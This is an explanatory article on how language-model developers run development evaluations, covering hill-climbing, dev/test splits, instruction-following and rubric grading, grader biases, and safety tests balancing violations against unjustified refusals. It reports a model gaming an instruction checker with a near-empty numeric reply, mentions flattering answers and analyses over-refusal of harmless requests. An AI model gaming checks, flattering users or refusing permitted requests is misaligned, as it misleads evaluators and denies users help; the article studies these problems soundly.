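# Development evaluations in language model training: measuring helpfulness, safety and factuality, and optimising against the scores

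## What development evaluations are and where they enter training

A development evaluation is a test that the builders of a language model run repeatedly during training to decide what to change next. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and training sets the billions of numbers it uses to make those predictions. Outsiders see few results from development evaluations. Most published scores come from later tests, on a model that is finished or close to it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, covers only tests that the company ran on a "near-final release checkpoint".

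A team training a language model may get a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in training, every few days. The latest checkpoint might follow formatting instructions better than last week's, but start inventing book titles and refusing to explain how to get rid of old paint. The team has to decide whether to keep the change that produced it, and what to try next. Reading a few dozen answers helps, but two colleagues who read different answers will form different opinions, and neither will remember last month's checkpoint well enough to compare. So the team runs the same prompts on every checkpoint and marks the answers the same way. The marks can be fairly crude and still be useful, since the team mostly needs to know whether this checkpoint is better than the last one.

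Most of this testing measures safety, helpfulness and factuality. Safety, as in the paint example, is whether the model keeps to the developer's policy on harmful content, ideally without refusing harmless requests. Helpfulness, as in the formatting example, is whether it does what the user asked. Factuality, as in the book titles example, is whether its statements are true.

### The stages of training

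Builders train a language model in stages, and they can test it during any of them.

The first stage, initial training or pre-training, has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Tests at this stage mainly guide choices about data. Google chose the final mix of training data for its first Gemini models by training smaller models on different mixes and comparing them. A later version of *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's technical report on those models, describes how Google also monitored toxic language during pre-training. The team had the model continue 10,000 harmless openings from a public collection, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The average score stayed around 6%.

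The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People or another model write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Developers can include examples of proper refusals, as xAI did for Grok 4 Fast.

Writing example answers is slow, and recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Developers therefore also collect human ratings of the model's own answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings.

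Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the ratings come from people. "Post-training" and, in its broad sense, "fine-tuning" refer to everything after the initial stage.

Reward models and development evaluations both score answers, but the scores are used differently. The training algorithm acts automatically on the reward model's score for each answer. A development evaluation gives a score for a whole checkpoint, which people read to decide what to do. Both scores are optimisation targets, and they can go wrong in related ways.

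*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), an account of safety testing at Google DeepMind, uses the Collingridge dilemma to describe the drawback of testing early. The dilemma is an old observation from technology policy that people understand a technology's consequences best once it is in wide use, when it is hard to change. Developers can change a model more in response to a test during training than to one just before release. But the earlier test has to detect, from a half-finished model's answers to artificial prompts, some signal about harm that would only happen months later among real users. Whether a given test does that is an empirical question, and re-running the test every few days doesn't answer it.

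### Hill-climbing

The basic procedure is nicknamed hill-climbing. Developers make a change, measure the score, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. Suppose, for example, that the test has 200 questions and the current checkpoint gets 120 right.

1. The team reads the 80 wrong answers, sees that many involve converting units, and adds worked conversions to the fine-tuning data. The next checkpoint gets 132 right. The team keeps the change.
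2. Someone suspects that long answers breed mistakes, so the team fine-tunes for shorter ones. The score drops to 126. The team throws this checkpoint away and goes back to the one with 132.
3. From there the team adds examples of date arithmetic. The score rises to 138, and the change stays.

The team is now at 69%, up from 60%. (Six questions out of 200 is a small enough gain that luck could explain the last step, a problem that gets worse the more often the team goes round the loop.)

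The nickname comes from an optimisation algorithm that repeatedly makes small improvements to a starting solution. Osmani (2025), in *An Engineer's Guide to AI Code Model Evals*, which draws on work on Gemini's coding abilities at Google, pictures each version of a model as a point on a landscape whose height is the test score. In Osmani's account, engineers measure a baseline, analyse the failures, make a targeted change, measure again and repeat. The algorithm uses only the score, but engineers also examine the wrong answers and treat them "like bug reports", which lets them make far better guesses about what to try. Examining them also lets much more information about the test into the model than a single score per round would.

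Osmani also warns about local maxima, points on the landscape where every small step leads down although a higher peak exists elsewhere. In practice, this tends to show up as a change that improves the measured skill but damages one that nobody was measuring. In the example above, the 200 questions would not reveal that the new checkpoint writes worse letters. Osmani recommends keeping a broad collection of tests and checking all of them after each change.

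Few published examples show a team raising an evaluation score through successive changes, and they usually give only the starting and final scores. The original December 2023 text of *Gemini* includes one for factuality. The team compared the final fine-tuned Gemini Pro with a version fine-tuned without any work aimed at factual accuracy. Human fact-checkers found inaccuracies in 7.9% of that version's answers to fact-seeking prompts and in 3.4% of the final model's. On a set of prompts that have no good answer, such as questions with a false premise, the version without factuality work correctly held back 0% of the time and the final model about 69%. The team did not report how many changes it tried or discarded along the way.

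The phrase has since spread well beyond the companies that train large models. In a 2026 session for app developers, Apple used "hill climb" as an ordinary verb for improving an AI feature guided by evaluation scores. Manning's *Evaluation*, a chapter in a textbook on RLHF, claims more broadly that most evaluation of language models exists to give builders useful signals for new models, which would make the table of scores published at release a by-product.

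### Where the term comes from

The practice of development evaluation is older than the name, which came into public use with Google's Gemini report as a label for one of several kinds of test. In the December 2023 version, the Gemini Team wrote that it ran these tests "for the purpose of 'hill-climbing' throughout training and fine-tuning Gemini models". The later version dropped "hill-climbing" and gave the purpose as "improving on responsibility criteria throughout pre- and post-training". Both versions list helpfulness (instruction following and creativity), safety and factuality as the subjects of the tests.

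The new phrase doesn't quite fit the list, because creativity is not really a responsibility criterion. The team gave no reason for the change, and there is little sign that its practice changed. The 2023 text describes the team re-running its evaluations after each attempt to reduce a harm. According to the later text, the team was still hill-climbing, relying "heavily" on internal sets of harm-inducing prompts to see whether the model was getting safer and more helpful.

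Both versions describe development evaluations alongside other kinds of testing. Red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses, has its own paragraph in the 2023 version and is the fourth item on the list in the later one.

| Kind of testing | Who runs it | When | What flows back to the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development evaluation | The model's own builders, with internal tests or public academic benchmarks | Throughout training and fine-tuning | Scores and failures, as the basis for the next change |
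| Assurance evaluation | A group outside the development team | Usually at the end of a key milestone or training run | High-level insights only |
| External evaluation | Independent expert groups outside the company | No fixed point; reports arrive periodically | Results, which also go to governance groups |
| Red teaming | Specialist internal teams | Ongoing, with less structure than the other tests | Weaknesses, for fixing the model and improving the other tests |

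The most important difference between development and assurance evaluations is how much the development team can see. The team can look at every wrong answer on its own tests. From an assurance evaluation it gets only general findings, such as "medical advice needs work", and the testers keep the prompts hidden in a separate set. When tests are run also depends on the risk. Google ran its safety-policy tests on every fine-tuned checkpoint that went into one of its product areas, but tested for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, only on certain checkpoints whose abilities had grown significantly.

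Weidinger and colleagues attribute the split to two goals of safety evaluation, improving models and improving decisions, which they call "overlapping but distinct". Development evaluations serve the first goal. Builders use them to see how a checkpoint performs on a category of the safety policy and how it compares with earlier checkpoints and similar models. Assurance evaluations serve the second goal and come before the decision on public release. A test that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other. Builders want a fast, detailed test that they can soon run again. To keep up with the demand, the Gemini teams used automatic classifiers meant to imitate human raters. The people who decide on release can wait longer for results, but they need a test that the builders had no chance to prepare for.

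The two are closer together in Google's guidance for outside developers who build on its models, where development evaluations show how the model is doing "compared to its launch criteria" and whether a fix aimed at those criteria has worked. The criteria give developers a point at which to stop, which plain hill-climbing lacks. For Gemini, a review council at Google DeepMind set specific targets in key areas such as child safety, so the developers were not the only ones who decided how well the model had to do. Still, a team that tests against its targets every week will eventually produce a checkpoint that meets them on the team's own prompts, which is weaker evidence than meeting them on prompts the team has never seen.

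Google has continued to use this vocabulary, though somewhat inconsistently. In April 2025, when critics asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out without a model card (the short safety and performance document that usually accompanies a release), a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". The statement gave no results, and the lack of published results was roughly what the critics were complaining about. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes "Training/Development Evaluations" that run continuously during and after training. Its non-exhaustive list of testing types does not use the term "assurance evaluations", but it includes red teaming by specialists outside the development team and safety reviews before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card from September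 2026, still uses the heading "Training and Development Evaluation Results". Both cards warn that their scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because the company keeps revising its internal tests.

### Training set, development set, test set

The distinction between development and final evaluation comes from machine learning's standard three-way split of data. The training set holds the examples used to adjust the numbers inside the model. The development set, often called the validation set, holds examples that the model does not train on and that its builders use to choose between versions. The builders use the test set only once, after they have chosen a version, to take a final measurement.

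The Gemini report gives an example of this split. Gemini Ultra's best-known result was 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The team had the model reason through each question 32 times. If enough of the attempts agreed, the common answer counted. Otherwise, the model's single most likely direct answer did. The team used the benchmark's validation questions to choose how much agreement was enough. If it had tried different thresholds on the test questions and reported the best result, some of the score would have been due to luck.

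When a team picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score is likely to be too high because of luck, even if no test questions leaked and nobody cheated. Suppose a team has ten equally good checkpoints, each able to answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind, and tests them on the same 200 questions. Some will score above 70% by chance and some below, and the best of the ten will typically score around 75%. If the team picks that checkpoint and tests it on 200 fresh questions, its score will most likely fall back to about 70%.

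Besides luck, scores rise because engineers read the failures and add similar training examples. The model then improves faster on the kind of question in this test than on others. Some teams, Osmani writes, also add the failed questions and their correct answers to the next round of training. This "error-driven training" can fix real weaknesses, but it also makes part of the development set training data, so the score on those questions then partly measures memorisation. Osmani therefore advises doing it selectively.

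A small amount of extra training can raise a benchmark score considerably. The Gemini Team reported an experiment on HellaSwag, a popular test of common-sense sentence completion. After a hundred additional steps of fine-tuning on website extracts that corresponded to the benchmark's training set, Gemini Ultra scored 96.0% on the validation questions. The score the team chose to publish, without that extra material, was 87.8%. The comparison is rough, since the model saw one worked example in the prompt in the first case and ten in the second, but the difference probably doesn't reflect an improvement in common sense. The team took the result as a sign that benchmark scores depend on what is in the training data, and added its own tests, written from material that was not on the web.

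Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons for testing with prompts that a model's developers cannot see. One is contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. The other is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

A development score can remain useful for comparing checkpoints even after the team has used it to make many choices. If one checkpoint beats another by fifteen points on the team's own questions, it is probably better, at least at that kind of question. But the winning score is not a reliable estimate of how often the model will be right for its users. To estimate that, the team needs questions it did not use to make those choices.

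## Measuring helpfulness

A program can check the answer to a sum. It is harder to score a polite but firm letter to a landlord, written in under 200 words and without the word "unfortunately", because many different letters would be acceptable. Developers mostly measure helpfulness on such requests in three ways. They check whether the answer followed each instruction, ask people which of two answers they prefer, or have an automated grader (a model that scores other models' answers) mark the answer against a list of criteria. The first method works for the word limit, but a person or an automated grader has to judge whether the letter is firm.

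### Checking each instruction

The Gemini Team tested its models on an internal set of difficult prompts, each with one to dozens of instructions. Human raters received the prompt, the model's answer and a list of the separate instructions, and marked whether the answer followed each one. *Gemini* reports both per-instruction accuracy, the share of all instructions that the model followed, and full-response accuracy, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction.

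| Model | Per-instruction accuracy | Full-response accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, Google's previous model | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemini (with Pro) | 77.8% | 38.5% |
| Gemini Advanced (with Ultra, the larger model) | 87.4% | 54.1% |

The gap between the columns has a simple cause that still applies, though these models are long obsolete. If a model follows each instruction with probability *p*, and its misses are independent, it satisfies all *n* instructions in a prompt with probability *p*ⁿ. At 77.8% per instruction, that comes to 37% for four instructions and 8% for ten. The Gemini Team found that the misses were spread widely across answers, which is roughly what this calculation assumes.

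In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the number of instructions by adding one to ten compatible instructions, such as a required keyword or a banned punctuation mark, to each of 216 writing tasks. All the models they tested did worse as the number grew. The decline was regular enough that a simple regression, fitted on prompts with up to nine instructions, predicted the success rate at ten to within about three percentage points.

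Per-instruction accuracy and full-response accuracy can rank checkpoints differently. Suppose a test has 100 prompts with five instructions each. Checkpoint A misses one instruction in 50 answers and none in the others, so it scores 90% per instruction and 50% on full responses. Checkpoint B gets 80 answers completely right but ignores four instructions in each of the other 20, so it scores 84% per instruction and 80% on full responses. A team would keep A if it hill-climbed on per-instruction accuracy, but B if it used full-response accuracy.

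Per-instruction accuracy and full-response accuracy also lead the team to fix different failures. Per-instruction accuracy counts every fixed miss equally, so it helps to find the kind of instruction that fails most often, and prompts with dozens of instructions dominate the score. Full-response accuracy doesn't rise when the team fixes one of four misses in an answer. The quick gains are in answers that miss a single instruction, so the team may end up neglecting the longest prompts. Full-response accuracy is closer to the user's view when any miss spoils the answer, as with an abstract that exceeds a journal's word limit, but it's too harsh when the user can delete a stray comma. Both scores come from the same marks, so there is little reason not to compute both.

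Human raters are slow, so many tests use only instructions that a program can check. One such test is IFBench, from the research institute Ai2. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, includes IFBench in the index it uses to compare models' overall ability (Ai2, 2026).

Such a program checks specific instructions exactly but does not assess the rest of the answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked for an answer containing exactly five numbers. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and received full credit. Three automated graders gave that reply an average of 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer when the five-number instruction was removed. Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher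 IFBench scores tended to write worse answers.

Replacing the program with a language model as grader doesn't help, at least for things a program can count. On prompts with five instructions, Harada and colleagues found that 57.4% of responses followed every instruction when a program checked them, but 81.5% did when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded them. On prompts with more instructions, the program's figure fell to 21.3% and GPT-4o's to 65.7%, less than half as large a drop.

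### Comparing two answers

People can usually say which of two poems they prefer, even though no checklist can settle whether a poem is good. In a blind side-by-side comparison, raters see two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which model wrote each one. The Gemini Team converted each rating to a number between −1.5 and 1.5, positive if the rater preferred model A and negative if they preferred model B, and averaged the numbers into a side-by-side score. On coding prompts, Gemini Advanced scored +0.13 against the smaller Gemini.

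The same score can show whether a change made a model worse. When the team added training on images, it compared the new model with one trained only on text, on text-only prompts. The score was +0.01 ± 0.01, so the image training had not made text answers worse.

An average doesn't show how the raters split, though. On a scale with half-point steps, a score of +0.15 could mean that 30 raters in 100 slightly prefer A and 70 see no difference, or that 55 strongly prefer A and 45 strongly prefer B. In the second case, shipping A will annoy a lot of people.

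The win rate distinguishes the two cases. It is the share of comparisons that A wins, usually counting a tie as half a win. A's win rate is 65% with the first group of raters and 55% with the second.

With many checkpoints to compare, developers often convert wins into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each model has a rating *R*, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

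$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

On the Elo scale, a win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of about 35 points, and 65% to about 108. In chess, a player's rating changes after each game by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and predicted results. A saved checkpoint, unlike a chess player, doesn't improve or decline between games, so the order of its comparisons shouldn't matter. Developers can instead fit the ratings to all the results at once, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for win probability up to a change of scale.

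Elo ratings are relative. Adding 200 points to every model's rating doesn't change the predicted win rates, and a high rating may only mean that the other models are poor. The system also gives each model a single rating for all tasks. If raters prefer model A for poems and model B for code, which model ranks higher depends on how many of the prompts ask for poems.

### Grading against a rubric

A preference score says little about what to fix. A rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular prompt, gives more detail. HealthBench, OpenAI's public test on health conversations, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. It works like this:

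1. Physicians write criteria for a conversation and give each a number of points, negative for things that the answer should avoid.
2. The model under test writes the next reply.
3. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the reply and decides for each criterion separately whether the reply meets it.
4. The score is the sum of points for the criteria met, divided by the most points a perfect reply could earn. The test's overall score is the average across conversations.

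Suppose the user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking when the pain began and 4 for plain language, and deducts 8 for recommending a prescription drug. A plainly worded reply that advises emergency care but recommends a prescription drug and doesn't ask when the pain began gets 6 points out of 20, or 30%.

Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, and OpenAI now adjusts for this. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version about clinicians' own questions, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters by which its average answer exceeds 2,000. On the original test it loses 2.99. Shorter answers gain at the same rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores, out of 100, with the unadjusted score in brackets:

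| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 (57.2) | 56.5 (58.4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 (64.1) | 57.0 (55.6) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 (68.2) | 58.3 (56.9) |

On the original HealthBench, the length adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first to last among the three models. A team that hill-climbed on the unadjusted score could easily have kept a change that did little but lengthen answers. OpenAI also considers the original test close to its noise ceiling for frontier models, where score differences no longer mean much. It recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress.

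*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Meta benchmark of 1,645 conversations, counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote for it, rather than awarding points. GPT-5, the best model when the benchmark launched, met every criterion for 86.9% of single messages with many instructions, but for only 73.9% of conversations in which it had to remember earlier instructions.

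A grader is only as good as its criteria. Those in Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial advice, each had to cover one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain everything the grader needed to decide. "Gives good tax advice" would fail on all counts. A second expert then reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. Such care seems to pay. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a benchmark on which graders became about 27% more accurate with expert-written criteria in place of model-written ones. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' was 0.20 without a rubric and 0.63 with one. (Developers also use rubric scores as training rewards, which gives the model a reason to find their gaps.)

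### Checking the grader

To validate an automated grader, a team has people mark a sample of the same answers and measures how well the two sets of marks agree. People also disagree with each other, so the sensible baseline is how well two people agree. HealthBench includes physicians' marks for this purpose. It measures agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common one.

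*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical search summaries, repeated the check on 3,000 of the marked responses. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, almost the same as OpenAI's original 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical models, used the open model Gemma 4 31B as its grader. Gemma scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 against one another, so Gemma disagreed with a given physician about as often as another physician would. Physicians evidently disagree quite a lot, which makes this a limited guarantee of reliable grading.

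Graders can also agree well on average but differ consistently on certain types of criteria. Compared with GPT-4.1, Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on general ones, so no single correction could make their scores comparable. A team that changes graders halfway through development therefore has to re-grade the old checkpoints with the new grader, or it will mistake differences between the graders for progress.

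Many graders share some biases. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve graders with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The graders chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for humans. For overall quality, the gap was 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and close to zero when the lengths were similar.

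Formatting can influence verdicts even more. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.10 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.76 for the other four. On a subset of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average.

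The evidence on whether graders favour the answer they see first is mixed. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and on average the graders chose whichever answer came first both times in 15% of comparisons. Soumik found almost no such bias. Grader strength explains part of the difference, since the stronger graders in *PRIMEAPE* were also nearly neutral, while some small ones were strongly biased. But Llama 3.3 70B was a grader in both studies and favoured the first answer only in *PRIMEAPE*, so the test design probably matters too. Soumik used identical answers, which encourage graders to call a tie. Order is more likely to affect the verdict when the two answers are different but similar in quality.

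Graders also tend to favour answers from their own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues found this in nine of the twelve pairings they examined, by margins of 5 to 11 points. This is a problem for any company that grades its checkpoints with its own models. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety, which suggests that specific criteria reduce the bias. *ProfBench* (2025), a rubric benchmark for science and business tasks, includes a grading method that keeps bias between models from three providers to 1% or less.

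The usual way to correct for answer order is to run each comparison twice with the answers swapped and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik combined this with a rubric and a request to reason step by step. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper model, reached 71% agreement, the best result in the study. For two other models, the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

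Polling several graders is of limited help. The five best graders in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other more than with the humans, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best grader alone. Requiring graders to give explanations is also a weak safeguard, since most explanations of wrong verdicts were coherent arguments for those verdicts.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews research finding that fake references and rich formatting sway human raters as well as models. Agreement with humans is a useful standard for a grader, but a grader can meet it partly by sharing their biases.

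### What the scores miss

All these methods judge the text of an answer, but users usually want the answer to help them get something done. A tenant who asks for a letter to a landlord, for example, may want a deposit back. A rater can judge whether the letter is firm and well written, but not whether the landlord paid, or whether the tenant gave up on the model and wrote the letter alone. The rater usually didn't write the prompt and has to guess what its author wanted. People can also prefer an answer because it flatters them, a problem that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

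For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to representative health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than those the first group wrote. These ratings measure the quality of the answers, but not whether patients understood the advice, followed it or got better.

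Developers draw on real use to try to narrow the gap between it and their evaluations. The Gemini Team tested models online as well as with hired raters, and used automated graders to monitor the models after release. OpenAI runs monitors over health conversations in ChatGPT and reported in June 2026 that the share of answers with a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The monitors can miss errors, and the mix of questions may have changed. Physicians have also reviewed more than 700,000 example answers modelled on real use. OpenAI turns their comments into new rubrics, so the next development evaluation can cover failures that nobody had anticipated.

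Real conversations can also supply the test prompts. OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. These prompts are deliberately hard, so the error rate on them is much higher than in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns against using it to estimate the ordinary rate. They also over-represent mistakes that users can spot, because users who believed a wrong answer had no reason to flag it.

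## Measuring safety without rewarding refusal

A model's helpfulness score generally rises when it does more of what users ask. Safety tests cover requests it should decline, such as how to poison a neighbour's dog. A model that declines every question about dogs would also pass this test, so developers include requests that look risky but should be answered, such as which houseplants are poisonous to dogs.

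### From a written policy to a set of prompts

A safety test starts with a written policy that defines what counts as a violation. Google DeepMind's policy for Gemini 3 Pro has six categories: sexual abuse of children, hate speech, dangerous content (such as instructions for causing real-world harm), harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. xAI's standard refusal test is narrower and measures whether a model will help with serious crimes. An answer recommending a useless herbal cure for diabetes would count against Gemini but does not clearly fall within xAI's test, so the companies' scores are not comparable.

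The policy also determines which refusals are wrong. While working on its first Gemini models, Google tested a request for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older system wrote the page. The newer model called the project ethically questionable, explained that the Earth is not flat, and suggested clear disclaimers in case the page was satire. Google considered the second answer both safer and more helpful. Yet none of the six categories above covers the shape of the Earth, so a grader with only that list would have to mark the refusal as unjustified. (Google's separate rules for users do forbid misinformation.)

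With the categories settled, the team needs prompts. Adversarial prompts try to draw out a violation, either by asking directly or through a jailbreak, a wording designed to get round the model's safety training. Borderline prompts touch on the same subjects but ask for something the policy allows. For the first Gemini models, Google built its adversarial text prompts as follows:

1. Human testers collected and checked example prompts, called seeds, for each category of the policy.
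2. A capable language model wrote many more prompts from the seeds, in 12 languages and for uses ranging from code generation to text editing.
3. The team repeatedly filtered and rewrote the prompts, with people reviewing the results.
4. The team split the prompts between development and assurance evaluations.

The seeds keep the generated prompts close to requests that people have judged relevant, but they also largely limit the test to variations on ideas the testers already had. Google used a similar method to write harmful requests for the fine-tuning data, sorted into about 20 types of harm. If the training and test prompts are very similar, a good score mostly shows that the model handles familiar kinds of request.

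Experienced content moderators found the pictures and wrote the questions for the image tests, because computer-generated images might not match the variety that users upload. Early models sometimes gave answers that broke the policy. The team found that training on safe answers to text-only requests did little to make answers safer when requests combined text and images, so it wrote training examples with images. Scores on the image tests then improved notably.

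### Two rates that need each other

The violation rate is the share of test prompts on which the model's answer breaks the policy. An unjustified refusal, which many developers call an over-refusal, is a refusal of a request that the policy allows. Developers measure violations and unjustified refusals on different prompts.

Suppose a test has 1,000 adversarial prompts and 1,000 borderline ones. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect violation rate of 0% but an unjustified refusal rate of 100%. Real checkpoints fall in between. Suppose checkpoint A violates the policy on 2% of the adversarial prompts and refuses 30% of the borderline ones, while checkpoint B violates it on 4% and refuses 5%. A team that hill-climbed on the violation rate alone would keep A.

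Whether A is the better choice depends partly on how often each kind of request comes up. If a million real requests include 1,000 adversarial and 20,000 borderline ones, A gives 20 harmful answers and needlessly refuses 6,000 requests, while B gives 40 harmful answers and needlessly refuses 1,000. Choosing A therefore prevents 20 harmful answers but adds 5,000 needless refusals. That makes A the worse choice if the harmful answers are tasteless jokes, but possibly the better one if they are instructions for making a weapon.

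Researchers began publishing paired test sets for this problem in 2023. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and a model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse it. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, used language models to produce 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not, along with a smaller set of harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

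Public prompts with fixed wording are prone to contamination. In 2026, Google DeepMind and xAI tested for refusals mainly with their own unpublished prompts. Google DeepMind describes its measure of unjustified refusals as the model's ability to respond to borderline prompts "while remaining safe". The safety condition matters because a model that answered everything would never refuse unjustifiably.

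### Grader errors and manual review

For the first Gemini models, Google trained its automatic classifiers on earlier conversations, which built the old policy into them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a more flexible grader, a pair of open models that classify content according to a written policy supplied with it. When the policy changes, the developer can supply the new text instead of training a new classifier.

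All graders make mistakes, and these are especially troublesome when real violations are rare. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts and the old checkpoint breaks the policy on 100 of them. The grader catches 95% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. Because acceptable answers are far more common than violations, about two thirds of its flags are false alarms. The new checkpoint then scores a point worse, and the table lists two possible reasons.

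| | Real violations | Correct flags | False alarms | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 100 | 95 | 198 | 2.9% |
| New checkpoint, if the grader wrongly flags 3% of acceptable answers | 100 | 95 | 297 | 3.9% |
| New checkpoint, if real violations double | 200 | 190 | 196 | 3.9% |

The first explanation is quite plausible. A model that stops giving one-line refusals and starts discussing sensitive subjects carefully gives the grader more text to misread. The score would look the same if real violations had doubled, so someone has to read the flagged answers.

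Reviewers who read only flagged answers won't find the violations that the grader missed. To estimate how many there are, they would also have to read a random sample of unflagged answers. It also helps to review the old checkpoint's flagged answers in the same way, because false alarms among the new checkpoint's flags don't explain its higher score if most of the old checkpoint's flags were false alarms too.

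Reviewers can also record how serious each violation is, because the violation rate counts a mildly insulting joke the same as working instructions for a bomb.

### Reading the Gemini 3.7 Flash results

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) gives the results of five automated development evaluations. Each figure is the difference in percentage points from the previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

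| Test | Change | Better direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +1.17 | Lower | Worse |
| Multilingual safety | −0.48 | Lower | Better |
| Image-to-text safety | No change | Lower | Same |
| Tone | −0.47 | Higher | Worse |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | Lower | Worse |

The first line shows that the grader marked more of Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers to text prompts as violations. It marked slightly fewer in the multilingual test and the same number with images. The tone score, which measures how objective the model sounds when it refuses, fell slightly. (A footnote names Gemini 3 Flash as the comparison for tone, while the column heading names 3.6 Flash. The footnote is probably left over from an earlier card.) The last line shows that the new model refused more borderline requests that it should have answered.

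Text violations and unjustified refusals both rose. If the changes are real, the model became slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than simply more cautious or more permissive. Google DeepMind says the two models perform similarly on safety and tone, "with low unjustified refusals".

The table gives only differences, so readers can't confirm from it that refusals are low. The missing starting rates matter just as much for violations. A rise of 1.17 percentage points means that violations more than doubled if Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the policy on 1% of text prompts, but rose by only about 6% if it did so on 20%.

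There are no error bars or numbers of prompts either, so a reader can't tell whether the changes are larger than chance would produce. Suppose the violation rate rose from 5% to 6.17%. With 1,000 separate prompts for each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2 points, and the rise could easily be luck. With 10,000 prompts each, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. (The margins would usually be somewhat smaller if both models answered the same prompts.)

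The results still show no dramatic change on the company's own tests. A ten-point jump in violations would have been visible and warranted an explanation, whatever the base rate.

Google DeepMind responds to the losses by saying that it expects some variation in automated results and has people review the flagged content. The review found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This is believable because, as the grader example shows, many false positives are to be expected when violations are rare. But an answer can break the policy without being egregious, and Google DeepMind doesn't report how many answers the reviewers read or how many fell into each group. The same sentence appears in all seven Gemini 3 cards discussed here, whether the scores went up or down. The review also looks for "egregious or dangerous material", which is sensible for checking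 harmful answers but of little use for judging whether a refusal was justified.

Manual red teaming offers some separate reassurance, as specialists outside the development team found content safety similar to or better than that of Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Comparing one card with the next

Google DeepMind warns against comparing scores across cards because both the prompts and the automated graders change. A new set of prompts might be harder, for instance, so both the old and new models would score worse on it. The difference between two models within one card can still be meaningful, presumably because both were tested on the same version. Adding up differences from several cards combines results from different versions of the test.

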